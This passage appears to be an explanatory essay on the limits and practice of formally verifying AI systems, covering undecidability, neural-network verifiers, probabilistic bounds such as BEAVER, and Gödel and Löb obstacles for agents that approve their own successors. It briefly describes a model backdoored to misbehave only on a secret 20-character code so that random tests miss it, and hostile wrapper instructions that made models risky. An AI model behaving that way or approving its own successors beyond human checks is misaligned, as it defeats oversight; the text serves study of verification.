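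A language model without tools is less obviously universal. *The hard problem of hard alignment* (2023), a blog post, argues that it is mathematically impossible to guarantee that a language model will never advocate violence. The post adapts the halting argument to a model that simulates a Turing machine, writes a harmless sentence for each step, and advocates violence if the machine halts.

The post's conclusion is too strong, because the author made up this model for the proof. The argument rules out a method that works for every language model, but it doesn't show that any model in use lacks a guarantee. For example, if software replaces everything a model writes with a sentence from a fixed list of harmless ones, the system will never advocate violence.

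The post also links to two proofs that language models with memory can simulate any Turing machine. Both assume unlimited storage. In one, the network calculates with numbers of unlimited precision. In the other, the model can read and write an external memory that grows as needed.

A real model on its own has fixed numerical precision and can process only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. With a vocabulary of 100,000 text fragments and a context window of a million fragments, the window can hold about 10^5,000,000 different texts. If the software always picks the most likely next fragment and receives no new input, the model must eventually stop or repeat itself, like any program with finite memory.

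So every question about such a model is decidable in principle, but nobody could check that many texts. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) suggests a practical limit of about 2⁸⁰ steps, or roughly 10²⁴. A usable proof about a language model has to rely on the system's structure, whether or not the system is universal.

### A search whose safety depended on the Riemann hypothesis

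A single claim about a single system can still be extremely hard to prove. Suppose a mathematician asks an agent to check an inequality for each whole number in turn and to send an email if it finds a counterexample. Whether the agent will ever send the email depends entirely on whether the inequality holds for every whole number.

Let σ(*n*) be the sum of the numbers that divide *n*, and let H_*n* be 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*n*. The inequality is

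σ(*n*) ≤ H_*n* + exp(H_*n*) log(H_*n*)

*The Riemann Hypothesis and Prime Numbers* (2026) gives the example of 10, whose divisors 1, 2, 5 and 10 add up to 18. The right side of the inequality is about 23.03, so the inequality holds easily. For 12, the two sides are much closer, with 28 on the left and about 28.32 on the right.

Lagarias (2001), in *An Elementary Problem Equivalent to the Riemann Hypothesis*, proved that the Riemann hypothesis is true exactly when the inequality holds for every *n*, with equality only at *n* = 1. The hypothesis, proposed in 1859, is that all the nonreal zeros of the Riemann zeta function lie on one line. It is equivalent to a tight bound on how much the number of primes up to *x* can differ from a standard estimate.

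Lagarias's proof uses two results by Guy Robin. One is that if the Riemann hypothesis is true, σ(*n*) is at most e^γ *n* log log *n* for all *n* from 5,041 upwards, where γ is about 0.577. The right side of Lagarias's inequality is always larger than this bound, and a computer check confirms his inequality for *n* up to 5,040.

If the hypothesis is false, there are constants C > 0 and β < 1/2 such that σ(*n*) exceeds e^γ *n* log log *n* by at least C *n* log log *n* / (log *n*)^β for infinitely many *n*. The right side of the inequality exceeds e^γ *n* log log *n* by at most 7*n* / log *n*, which is smaller than that lower bound once *n* is large enough. The inequality therefore fails for infinitely many *n*, and the agent, given unlimited time and memory, eventually finds one and sends the email.

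We would have learned little from running the search for a while, because, as Lagarias notes, any counterexample would have to be very large. MacArevey (2026), in *On the Lagarias Inequality and Superabundant Numbers*, proves that the smallest counterexample, if there is one, must be a superabundant number, such as 12, 60 or 120, meaning that σ(*n*)/*n* is larger than for any smaller number. The search can therefore skip all other numbers. But there are infinitely many superabundant numbers, so even this faster search could never check them all.

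For this reason, nobody could say whether the agent would ever send the email until November 2026, when Alpöge released his and Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which has 17 million lines of Lean code. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof. Volunteers had confirmed that the code compiles and that it proves the hypothesis as defined in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. Several independent proof checkers had accepted it, including two that have been proved never to accept a false proof.

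*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that one checker verified the whole proof in 3 minutes and 15 seconds on 64 processor threads, and another took 28 minutes on 80 threads.

A complete certificate for the agent's search would also need a proof that its code computes both sides of the inequality correctly and a machine-checked proof that the hypothesis implies the inequality. Morrison posted Lagarias's equivalence as a challenge for Lean in *Lagarias criterion is equivalent to RH*. Until someone solves it, the link between the hypothesis and the inequality rests on proofs checked by hand.

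The search was always safe. It couldn't be guaranteed safe because mathematicians had no proof for 167 years, not because of undecidability. CSER writes that it takes deliberate effort to write a program that is unpredictable in principle. But a mathematician might make this request in the ordinary course of work, and an open-ended agent would carry it out. Before November 2026, a developer could have obtained a guarantee by withholding access to email and having the agent display its result on a screen.

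### Systems built to stop

Melo and colleagues also accept that nobody can check arbitrary AI systems. They conclude that developers should build systems from parts already proved to have the desired property, and combine them only in ways that preserve it. Above all, they want systems that always stop.

The simplest neural networks pass each input through a fixed number of layers, so they always finish after a fixed amount of arithmetic. If someone has written a judge, a program that takes an input and an output and determines whether the output is acceptable, we could run such a network on all 2^L inputs of L bits and run the judge on each input and its output. This would establish whether the network ever produces an unacceptable output, but it would usually take longer than a human lifetime. Faster methods exist for small networks.

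A more practical option is to run the judge while the system is in use. If the judge accepts an output, the system releases it. Otherwise, the system releases a stock output that the judge is known to accept. Every released output therefore passes the judge, whatever the network computes. This works with any model that always stops, but it adds running time, and the stock outputs are less useful than real answers. The hard part is writing the judge. Checking that a probability lies between 0 and 1, which is one of the paper's examples, is much easier than checking that advice is harmless.

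Loops can break the guarantee. A language model writes until it produces an end-of-text marker. It may never produce one, so developers stop it after a fixed number of fragments. An agent runs the model inside another loop, which may also run forever. Melo and colleagues add that the judge assesses only one output at a time. Outputs that are acceptable individually may be unacceptable together. For example, a judge that approves any purchase of up to 10 units will let the shopping agent buy two items for 8 each and overspend.

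They suggest preventing endless loops with a counter for the whole run, or with a parameter inside the model that fixes its output after a certain number of steps. They also suggest penalising a system in training for running too long, which might encourage it to stop but, unlike a counter, wouldn't guarantee it.

A system that always stops can still be hard to check, though. For example, a program could take a number *n*, run a computation C for *n* steps, and open the safe if C has halted by then. It stops on every input, but there is some *n* for which it opens the safe if and only if C eventually halts. To check every case, we therefore also need to limit the length of the input. A system can also be safe without stopping. The original shopping agent, with its budget check, can run forever without overspending. Stopping is useful because it always gives the judge a finished output to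 assess before anything happens.

### Proofs about 123 software libraries

In October 2026, AI-written proofs provided strong evidence for CSER's claim that particular programs can be verified. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a collaboration with Theorem, a software verification company, in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries (code that other programs use). The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests software by running it on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs.

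Claude turned existing fuzz tests into mathematical specifications. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), Claude proved for 239 entry points (places where a test calls the library's code) that the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion (a condition that the code checks as it runs). Each proof covers every input of less than 64 megabytes, of which there are more than 2⁵⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰, whereas a fuzz test tries one input at a time.

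The proofs described in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source* (Smith, 2026) have 900 times as many lines as the original seL4 proof. RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* reports that an independent tool called Rocq checked the proofs, which are about the compiled machine code and so don't depend on the compiler.

The work also uncovered hundreds of bugs that ordinary testing had missed. One, in an image decoder, appeared only with about 64 megabytes of input and more than 2 gigabytes of memory. Another was a counter that could drop below zero during decompression and make the program write outside its allocated memory. A third let a program bypass a restriction on loading files. Claude fixed bugs it found and wrote new proofs for the corrected code.

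These are claims of the form "never, on any input", up to a size limit, about real software that wasn't written with proofs in mind. They weaken the 2021 view that formal verification works only for highly restricted programs.

According to RBC-Ukraine, Anthropic stresses that the guarantees cover only the properties, inputs and assumptions stated in each proof. They apply to programs that do one thing at a time and include all the code they need, running on a model of a RISC-V processor and the Linux operating system. An image decoder that produced the wrong picture without crashing could still pass verification.

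Claude had existing fuzz tests as a starting point for its specifications. For most other properties, as Metz points out in *Cyber Defence*, someone must first write down how the software should behave, and designers can't anticipate everything that will go wrong.

The libraries also have a structure that a proof can follow, because programmers wrote them as functions with particular jobs, whereas nobody wrote a neural network's weights this way.

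## What can be proved about a neural network, and at what cost

People who verify neural networks mostly ask one kind of question. If the input lies anywhere in a given region, does the output always stay in an allowed set? Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, write it as

∀x ∈ 𝒳, ψ(f(x))

where *f* is the function that the network computes, 𝒳 is the region and ψ is the condition on the output. The most common version concerns image classifiers. Suppose a network correctly labels a photograph as a stop sign. The claim is that it gives the same label to every image in which no pixel differs from the photograph by more than a small amount ε.

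### Bounds and cases

Many networks are built from units called ReLUs, which leave a positive number unchanged and replace a negative one with 0. Take two inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, each between 0 and 1, and let

y = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

One of the two terms is always 0 and the other is the distance between the inputs, so *y* never exceeds 1. Suppose we want a verifier to prove the weaker claim that *y* is at most 1.5.

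Interval bounds, the method that needs the least computation, calculates the lowest and highest value that each number in the network could have, layer by layer. Here *x*₁ − *x*₂ lies between −1 and 1, so the first ReLU lies between 0 and 1. The same goes for the second, so *y* lies between 0 and 2. This bound is correct, but it doesn't prove the claim, because the method doesn't account for the two units sharing their inputs. For *y* to reach 2, *x*₁ would have to be 1 and 0 at the same time.

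Splitting the problem into cases fixes this. If *x*₁ ≥ *x*₂, the second unit is 0 and the first is at most 1. If *x*₁ < *x*₂, the first unit is 0 and the second is at most 1. Either way *y* is at most 1, which proves the claim.

A better kind of bound can sometimes avoid the split. When *z* lies between −1 and 1, ReLU(*z*) is never above the line (*z* + 1)/2. Adding these lines for the two units cancels the inputs and gives *y* ≤ 1. But linear bounds can also be loose. For ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂) + ReLU(*x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1), the lines add up to *x*₁ + 1/2, which only shows that the sum is at most 1.5. The true maximum is again 1, and proving it this way requires splitting on both units, which makes four cases.

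With *n* units there can be 2ⁿ cases. Practical verifiers use branch and bound to try to avoid checking most of them. The verifier calculates bounds, stops if they prove the claim, and otherwise splits on one unit and tries again on each half. One good bound can settle a huge number of cases. A verifier that only calculates bounds is sound but incomplete, because it sometimes has to return "unknown". Splitting for as long as necessary makes it complete, but may take exponential time.

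Loose bounds get worse with depth because each layer starts from the overly wide ranges of the one before. Vorobyov and Ilyushin saw this when they replaced linear bounds with interval bounds in part of the calculation to save memory. In a network with four layers of 256 units, the final bounds moved by up to 5.6. With six layers, they moved by up to 792. The bounds were still correct but would have proved very little.

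### Why the worst case is hard

In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues showed that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. Every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly can be reduced to any NP-complete problem, and nobody knows an algorithm that solves all NP-complete problems quickly.

Verification is hard because a network can encode a logic puzzle. In 3-SAT, each variable is true or false, and the task is to determine whether some choice of values satisfies every clause in a list. A clause might be "*a* is true, or *b* is false, or *c* is true". Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe test problems that turn such puzzles into networks with a single hidden layer. Each input is a number between 0 and 1 that stands for one variable. For the clause above, a unit can compute ReLU(*b* − *a* − *c*),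 which is 1 if the clause fails and 0 if it holds, as long as the inputs are exactly 0 or 1. Two more units per variable detect inputs that are not exactly 0 or 1. The claim that no permitted input satisfies all the clauses is then true exactly when the puzzle has no solution, so a verifier that was always exact and fast would solve every such puzzle fast.

This result describes the worst case over all networks, so it doesn't imply that any particular network is hard to verify. In the 2026 competition, four of the 13 tools solved all 100 of the encoded puzzles, which had up to 100 variables. The result also doesn't apply to a verifier that may answer "unknown". One bad input is enough to show that a claim is false, and anyone can check that input by running the network, but the shortest proof of a true claim may be enormous.

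Developers can also train a network to be easier to verify, but this makes it less accurate. Ladner and colleagues give figures for six image classifiers trained this way. One, which sorts small photographs into ten classes, classified 83.5% of test images correctly. For 66.0% of the test images, a verifier could prove that the correct label was stable when each pixel could change by up to 2/255 of its range. A network with the same design, trained for changes of up to 8/255, classified only 57.2% correctly, with proofs for 35.5%. Even for networks trained to be easier to verify, 2,994 of 60,000 claims were still unsettled after 1,000 seconds each.

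### Transformers

Language models are transformers, networks that process a sequence of text fragments and calculate how much each position should draw on the others. In *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) studied encoders, which read a text and return one number, as a spam filter might. They asked whether an algorithm can determine if any text makes a given encoder return 1. Proving that an encoder never returns 1 means showing that no such text exists.

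The answer depends on the encoder's arithmetic and the length of the text. If texts can be arbitrarily long and the encoder calculates with unlimited precision, the problem is undecidable, at least for encoders with certain common theoretical features, such as attention that goes entirely to the highest-scoring positions. It stays undecidable even if the number of bits grows only with the logarithm of the text's length. Sälzer and colleagues found that the problem becomes decidable if the text's length is limited, or if the encoder uses fixed-width arithmetic, in which every number has the same number of bits however long the text is.

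Deployed models meet both conditions, so the problem is decidable for them, but solving it may take too much computation. With a length limit, the problem is NP-complete if the limit is written out as that many marks, which count toward the size of the input. If the limit is written as an ordinary number, which takes only a few digits, the problem is complete for NEXPTIME, a much larger class. With fixed-width arithmetic and no length limit, the problem is NEXPTIME-hard when the encoder may use any representation of positions in the text. It has been proved that no polynomial-time algorithm can solve a NEXPTIME-hard problem, whereas for NP-complete problems this is only believed.

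These are again worst cases over a whole class of encoders. Sälzer and colleagues expect verification to be no easier for transformers that also write text, because the designs they mention contain an encoder or something at least as expressive.

### What verifiers could do in 2026

The annual competition gives a fair picture of the state of the art because the organisers run every tool on comparable rented machines with fixed time limits. The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branch and bound on a graphics processor (GPU). It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving 1,982 claims and finding counterexamples to 1,182. The table shows its results on five groups of problems.

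| Network | Parameters | Claim | Settled by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | The advice obeys a given rule throughout a region of flight conditions | 186 of 186 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | Every point in a box around a sentence's paraphrases gets the same class | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | The label is stable if each pixel changes by at most 1/255 | 123 of 200 |
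| TinyImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | The label is stable under small changes to the pixels | 177 of 200 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | The label is stable under small changes to between one and all 150,528 pixel values | 18 of 18 |

Some of this is real progress. When researchers first verified the aircraft networks, checking a single claim took seconds to days, and some checks never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 claims within a limit of 116 seconds per claim, many in about two seconds. The second-placed tool, Vibecheck, was written over two months with Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, mostly using Opus 4.8. It settled only 56 fewer problems than the winner and gave no wrong answers in the main track.

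The number of parameters in a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. α,β-CROWN handled 15 of the 18 claims about VGG16 in under half a minute each and the other three in about 18 minutes each, but it failed on 77 claims about transformers nearly 2,000 times smaller. Those transformers have only two or three layers, and their designers had simplified them to make verification possible. The designers also removed the claims that a basic method could prove, so the remaining ones are harder than average.

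One tool, ACT, reported that all 200 transformer claims were true, taking about a second for each. No other tool solved more than 123. ACT's result may be right, but the competition doesn't establish that, because the people who built this group of problems had removed nearly all the cases for which they could find a counterexample. A program that printed "proved" every time would have received the same score. Elsewhere in the main track, ACT gave ten answers that the organisers counted as wrong.

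Verifiers are programs and have bugs. The competition organisers recorded 94 wrong answers or missing counterexamples for one leading tool, NeuralSAT, and one for the winner. Many verifiers also assume exact real arithmetic, while the deployed network rounds at every step, so a property proved by a tiny margin may fail in the deployed network. Ladner and colleagues list a longer-term goal of having tools output proofs that an independent checker can examine. Until tools do this, anyone relying on their results must also trust the verifier itself.

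A language model with 70 billion parameters, a common size among open models, is about 500 times the size of VGG16 and nearly a million times the size of the vision transformers. Memory is an immediate limit. Vorobyov and Ilyushin needed nearly 27 gigabytes to calculate bounds for a network with one hidden layer of 262,144 units, whose weights occupy only about 4 gigabytes. Dividing the work between two GPUs halved the memory each one needed. In full branch and bound, however, adjustable values that the verifier stores for every unit take up most of the memory, and dividing up the weights doesn't reduce it.

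More hardware would help with verifying larger networks, but the small region of inputs that each proof covers is a bigger problem. A proof about VGG16 covers only one photograph and its near neighbours. An open-ended system takes any text, and no list of small neighbourhoods covers all texts.

### There is no formula for harm

Even with a verifier that could handle a frontier model and every text that fits in its context window, the user would still have to supply ψ, the condition on the output. For the aircraft networks, engineers wrote rules in terms of distances, angles and speeds. For image classifiers, the rule is that the label shouldn't change when the picture changes only slightly. Neither approach works for "never give harmful advice", because the same words can be harmful to one reader and useful to another, and harmful content can be reworded without limit.

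The competition included sentence classifiers whose designers wanted guarantees for chatbots, for example that a bot recognises when someone is asking whether it is human. They generated paraphrases of a sentence, used a separate language model to convert each into a list of 30 numbers, and drew a box around the resulting points. The claim to check was that the classifier gives every point in the box the same answer. The best tools settled all 1,080 such claims, and 662 of them were false.

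Either verdict is hard to interpret. A counterexample is a point in the box that may not correspond to any actual sentence. Even with a proof that covers the whole box, a paraphrase that nobody generated may fall outside it. The proof also doesn't cover the model that turns sentences into numbers, which is much larger than the classifier.

Another approach is to let a program decide. In *BEAVER*, Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025) assume that someone supplies an oracle. This is a deterministic program like the judge that Melo and colleagues proposed, except that it reads only the response. The oracle could search for forbidden strings, analyse code for known weaknesses, or be a neural network trained to recognise toxic text. They state that harmfulness has no complete formal specification and that their guarantees are relative to the oracle. If the oracle accepts a cleverly phrased threat,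 the model could still make that threat after being proved always to satisfy the oracle. This is a wider version of the specification gap that Fedorin described for ordinary software.

The same problem is worse for internal states. The software library behind α,β-CROWN can calculate bounds for any number inside a network, not just for its outputs. For a small network, a verifier can already prove that a certain activation never exceeds a certain value anywhere in a region of inputs, and this takes about as much computation as proving a guarantee about behaviour. But someone would still have to specify which activations count as thinking X.

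### What a clean test record is worth

Because proofs of "never" are so hard to get for language models, many researchers settle for bounds on how often something happens. The simplest bounds come from testing. If a system fails with probability *p* on a randomly chosen prompt, the chance that *n* independent tests show no failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This chance is below 5% when *p* is larger than about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So after *n* tests without a failure, we can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 3/*n*.

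For 3,000 clean tests, this gives a failure rate of at most one in a thousand. A service that answers ten million requests a day could still fail 10,000 times a day. Lowering the bound to one in a billion would require three billion clean tests.

The bound also holds only for prompts drawn in the same way as the tests, and an attacker doesn't draw prompts at random. Suppose a model behaves well unless the prompt contains a particular 20-character code. Random prompts will practically never contain the code, so the tests will miss the bad behavior, and the bound, though correct, will be useless against anyone who knows the code. Pérez-Acle's countdown programs defeated time-limited tests in the same way.

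Safety guarantees weaken as a conversation gets longer. If each reply is known to be safe with probability at least 99%, whatever came before, then the guaranteed probability that all replies in a 100-reply conversation are safe is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) tries to slow this exponential decay. It divides conversations into types, called modes, and bounds the risk within a mode separately from the risk of moving between modes. In experiments, six language models were safer than the certified bounds guaranteed.

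### Bounds on one model's answers

A second source of chance is that a language model picks each fragment of its answer at random, according to the probabilities it has calculated. Even for a single prompt, a few sampled answers may all be fine while a rare one is not. BEAVER deals with this randomness by calculation instead of sampling.

BEAVER explores the tree of possible answers, starting from an empty answer. One run of the model gives the probability of every possible first fragment, and each fragment becomes a branch. BEAVER then picks the most probable unresolved branch. If the answer on that branch is unfinished, BEAVER runs the model again to extend it; otherwise, the oracle accepts or rejects it. At any moment, the total probability of accepted answers is a lower bound on the chance that the model's answer is acceptable, and 1 minus the total probability of rejected answers is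 an upper bound.

Suppose that after some exploration the accepted answers have a total probability of 0.63 and the rejected ones 0.15. The remaining 0.22 belongs to answers that BEAVER hasn't resolved, so the chance of an acceptable answer is between 0.63 and 0.85. These bounds have no confidence level, because nothing was sampled. Wadhwa and colleagues also prove that no other method can resolve every answer above a given probability with fewer runs of the model than always taking the most probable branch.

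Researchers tested BEAVER on five open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, checking for leaks of private information, insecure code and toxic text. A prompt counted as risky if the chance of an acceptable answer was below a chosen threshold. On the same budget, BEAVER proved up to 7.6 times as many prompts risky as a sampling-based method did. The researchers then sampled hostile instructions to wrap around a request. For every model and task, they found with 95% confidence that at least 42% of such instructions made the model risky.

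These results are impressive for models of this size, but most of them prove that a prompt is risky, which takes only a few probable bad answers. To prove that a prompt is safe, BEAVER has to find acceptable answers that together make up nearly all of the probability. That is feasible when the model gives one short answer a high probability. But for an answer 100 fragments long, even if the most likely fragment has a probability of 0.9 at every step, the most likely answer has a probability of about 0.00003, and the rest is spread over an enormous number of alternatives.

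The claim that a model sampling in this way will never produce a given short text is usually false. The standard formula for turning a network's last activations into probabilities gives every fragment a probability above zero, unless rounding reduces it to exactly zero. Any short text, including one that the oracle rejects, therefore has some chance of appearing in response to any prompt. That chance may be too small to matter in practice, but a guarantee that the text never appears has to come from outside the network, for instance from software that excludes certain fragments or blocks the finished answer.

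In *Formal Methods for Frontier AI Systems*, Gagandeep Singh (2026), who helped develop BEAVER, disputes the common opinion that formal methods are too rigid and unscalable for language models and agents. He argues that they can certify, for example, secure code generation and the risk of catastrophic answers in conversation, with guarantees that generalise better than benchmarks or red teaming (attempts by testers to provoke bad behaviour). BEAVER supports his claim about scale, since it works on models that no traditional verifier could handle. But it gives a probability for only one prompt and one oracle. Extending that to many prompts again requires sampling, so the result depends on where the prompts came from.

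### Testing a network and reading its weights

Agarwal (2026) argues in *No Certificate for Alignment* that better tools will never close these gaps. The paper's main result, a trilemma, is that no procedure for certifying that AI systems are aligned (that they behave as intended on every input) can be sound, complete and tractable at once, though any two of the three are possible together. A procedure is tractable if its running time is at most polynomial in the size of the system.

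Agarwal gives two reasons. The first combines the NP-completeness of network verification with Rice's theorem, though Agarwal concedes that only the NP-hardness applies to deployed language models. The second is that a fast procedure can try only finitely many inputs, and a system that passes on all of them may fail on others.

The paper illustrates the second reason with a system that has a single parameter, θ. The system takes a number between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 if the number is greater than θ, and 0 otherwise. It counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. A system with θ = 0.04 and one with θ = 0.06 give different outputs only for inputs between those values. If none of the test inputs falls there, the tests can't distinguish the aligned system from the misaligned one. More generally, for any *n* test inputs, there is a boundary of alignment for which a sound tester has to reject a range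 of aligned systems at least 1/(2(*n* + 1)) wide. With nine tests, that range is at least a twentieth of all the systems.

But anyone who can read θ can compare it with 0.05. The second reason applies to a procedure that learns about a system only by trying inputs, which is an unstated assumption of the proof. Agarwal claims that this barrier would remain even if NP-complete problems had fast algorithms, but that is wrong for a verifier that reads the weights. A fast algorithm for NP-complete problems could use the weights of any ReLU network to settle the standard question exactly for a whole region of inputs, without testing any of them.

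In the paper's own experiment, Agarwal trained a network with 32 hidden units to output at least 0.5 whenever both inputs were between 0.5 and 1. Interval bounds proved this for boxes covering up to 49% of that square, each containing infinitely many inputs, but were too loose to prove it for boxes covering 64% or more. Agarwal presents this failure as confirmation of the trilemma, but interval bounds were also too loose to prove *y* ≤ 1.5, and splitting into cases fixed that. The network was right on only 95% of a grid of test points, so the claim may also have been false for the full square, in which case no sound method could have proved it.

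For real networks, what remains of the trilemma is mostly the familiar fact that exact verification is hard in the worst case. Developers can tolerate this, because a verifier can reject some good systems and still be useful. The argument about finite tests is more serious for people who can't see the weights. A regulator or customer who can only send prompts to a model cannot distinguish a model that always follows a rule from one that follows it only on the prompts they tried. Running more tests shrinks the set of prompts on which the two models could differ, but can't eliminate that set when the range of prompts is unlimited.

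## Systems that change themselves or build successors

A proof about a program covers only the version it was written for. But developers retrain models, agents edit their own code and notes, and an agent that can write software can also write its own replacement. After each change, someone has to prove the guarantee again or show that the change couldn't have affected it, and there may be no such proof. If the system approves its own changes, it also needs a reason to trust the proofs that later versions will act on.

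### Safe programs that a theory cannot prove safe

Every formal proof belongs to a theory, which is a set of axioms with rules for deriving theorems from them. Kurt Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, from 1931, applies to any theory T that is consistent (it never proves both a statement and its negation), contains basic arithmetic, and has axioms that a program can list. Every such T has statements that it can neither prove nor refute. His second theorem is that no such T can prove its own consistency.

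Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, gives the standard proof of the first theorem. Proofs are finite texts, which we can encode as numbers, so T can express claims about its own proofs. There is a sentence G for which T proves "G is true exactly when T does not prove G". If T proved G, it could also prove that it had proved G, and would then prove that G is false. A consistent T therefore doesn't prove G, which makes G true. A refinement of the argument produces a sentence that a consistent T can neither prove nor refute.

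Gödel's second incompleteness theorem shows that a program can be safe even though the theory T cannot prove it. Suppose a program goes through all the proofs in T, one after another, and opens a vault if it finds a proof that 0 = 1. If T is consistent, the vault stays closed, but T can't prove this without proving its own consistency. A stronger theory that adds the consistency of T as an axiom can prove it, but there is another safe program that the stronger theory can't prove safe.

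Gumbau Mezquita correctly concludes that a verifier working in a fixed theory T must either miss some safe systems or issue false certificates. As with Pérez-Acle's rulebooks, this doesn't mean the verifier will miss any particular useful design. The proof about the shopping agent's budget needs only basic arithmetic, and it would still hold if the program proposing the purchases spent its time searching T for contradictions. Gödel's theorems are a problem only for a design whose safety depends on a question that T leaves open, and developers can usually choose a different design.

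*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (Hasan, 2026) makes a stronger claim. The Kolmogorov complexity of a text *x*, written K(*x*), is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A repetitive text has low complexity, while a random one has a complexity close to its length. Gregory Chaitin showed in 1974 that a theory can't prove that any specific text is more complex than a certain limit. Suppose a theory T proved, for some *x*, that K(*x*) is more than a billion bits. A program could then search T's proofs until it found one like this, and print that *x*. The program needs only the axioms of T, a search routine and the number one billion, which together take far less than a billion bits for any ordinary theory. So K(*x*) would be less than a billion bits, and T would have proved something false.

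Hasan applies this to records of an AI system's input, its output and the policy it should follow. If P(*x*) means that record *x* complies with the policy, then for large enough *n*, T never proves

P(*x*) ∧ K(*x*) > *n*

This is correct, but it doesn't imply Hasan's conclusion that no fixed verifier can certify every compliant record above a given complexity. T fails to prove the combined statement because it can't prove the second half, and a verifier only needs to prove the first. Suppose the policy is that answers may have at most a million characters. A random answer of 900,000 characters is very complex, but T can prove by counting its characters that it complies. T can likewise prove compliance with any policy that a program can check.

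Hasan recommends that systems attach a proof of compliance to each output instead. If the inference were right, this wouldn't work either, because some compliant outputs would have no proof in T to attach. A proof about fixed enforcement code, like the budget check, avoids this problem because it covers all outputs at once without referring to their complexity.

### Löb's theorem

People who trust a theory move easily from "T proves A" to "A". Martin Löb proved in 1955 that T itself can hardly ever justify this step. If Prov(A) stands for "T proves A", the theorem is:

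If T proves Prov(A) → A, then T proves A.

So T can prove "if I prove A, then A is true" only for statements that it proves anyway. The theorem follows from Gödel's second theorem in four steps:

1. Suppose T proves Prov(A) → A.
2. Add "A is false" to T as an axiom, and call the result T′. Since A is false in T′, T′ proves that T does not prove A.
3. If "A is false" led to a contradiction in T, that would be a proof of A in T. T′ can follow this reasoning too, so it proves that adding "A is false" to T causes no contradiction. In other words, T′ proves its own consistency.
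4. By Gödel's second theorem, T′ must be inconsistent. So "A is false" does lead to a contradiction in T, and T proves A.

### Why an agent cannot approve its equal

Suppose an agent takes an action only if it has proved in the theory T that the action is safe. It is considering a successor that runs faster but follows the same rule and uses the same theory. Before switching the successor on, the agent wants to prove that all of the successor's actions will be safe.

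The agent can read the successor's code and prove that if the successor takes action *b*, then T proves "*b* is safe". To conclude that *b* is safe, the agent also needs the statement "if T proves that *b* is safe, then *b* is safe" for every *b* the successor might consider, including the unsafe ones. But by Löb's theorem, if T proved this statement for an unsafe *b*, T would also prove that *b* is safe, and the agent itself would be free to take that action. The agent could add "whatever T proves is true" to T as an axiom and reason in the resulting stronger theory, but it still couldn't approve a successor that reasons in the stronger theory too. To do that, it would need an axiom that covers everything its own theory proves, including what follows from the axiom itself. By Löb's theorem, a theory with such an axiom would prove that 0 = 1, and therefore that every action is safe.

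The agent could still approve actions one at a time by proving each one safe, but then it would gain little from having a successor. Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, describes the same problem for a machine that builds an assistant that reasons in the same theory. If the assistant reports that it has proved A, the machine can't conclude that A is true. It has to get the proof and check every line, even though it already knows the proof will turn out to be correct.

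Weaver shows that it isn't enough to program the machine to treat "A is provable" as permission for whatever A permits. The machine may need to know that a statement holds for all numbers *n* but be able to prove only that each individual case is provable. It can't infer the general statement from this, and no consistent theory of the usual kind always allows that inference.

The obstacle also arises for agents that don't search for formal proofs. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent once an agent can form sentences that refer to themselves. Most models of agents in game theory and computer science build on these logics.

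Löb's theorem limits only what the agent can prove in T about T. A developer who trusts T can reason in a stronger theory and approve the agent and its successor together. This limit matters when nobody outside the system checks its successors, or when the successors are too many or too complicated for people to check.

### Ways round the obstacle

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff set out the problem in a 2013 paper on "tiling agents". *Seeking Collaborators*, a description of a later project, defines a set of properties as tiling if no self-modification will change them when both an agent and its successor have them.

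One response that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff considered uses a sequence of theories. T₁ consists of T and the assumption that whatever T proves is true, T₂ adds the same assumption about T₁, and so on. An agent that reasons in T₅ can approve a successor that reasons in T₄, because T₅ includes the assumption that whatever T₄ proves is true. But each generation has a weaker theory than the last, and the sixth, which has only T, can't approve a successor of the same kind.

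*Working through a small tiling result* suggests changing what the agent has to prove. In its example, a program may be offered chocolate, which it ought to accept, or the code of a successor. A program is good if it accepts the chocolate and every later program in every chain of accepted successors does too. Suppose a program accepts exactly those successors that T proves good. It can't accept a copy of itself, because T would have to prove that its own proofs of goodness are always right, which it can't do.

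The post therefore redefines a good program as one that accepts the chocolate and accepts only successors that T proves good in this same sense. The program can then easily prove that it is good, since it accepts no other successors. However, the proof no longer shows that the successors will accept the chocolate. That conclusion requires assuming that T's proofs are right, which people outside the system can do but the program can't. The method is also fragile. For instance, the program still rejects a successor that would accept its own successors given only a proof that a proof of their goodness exists.

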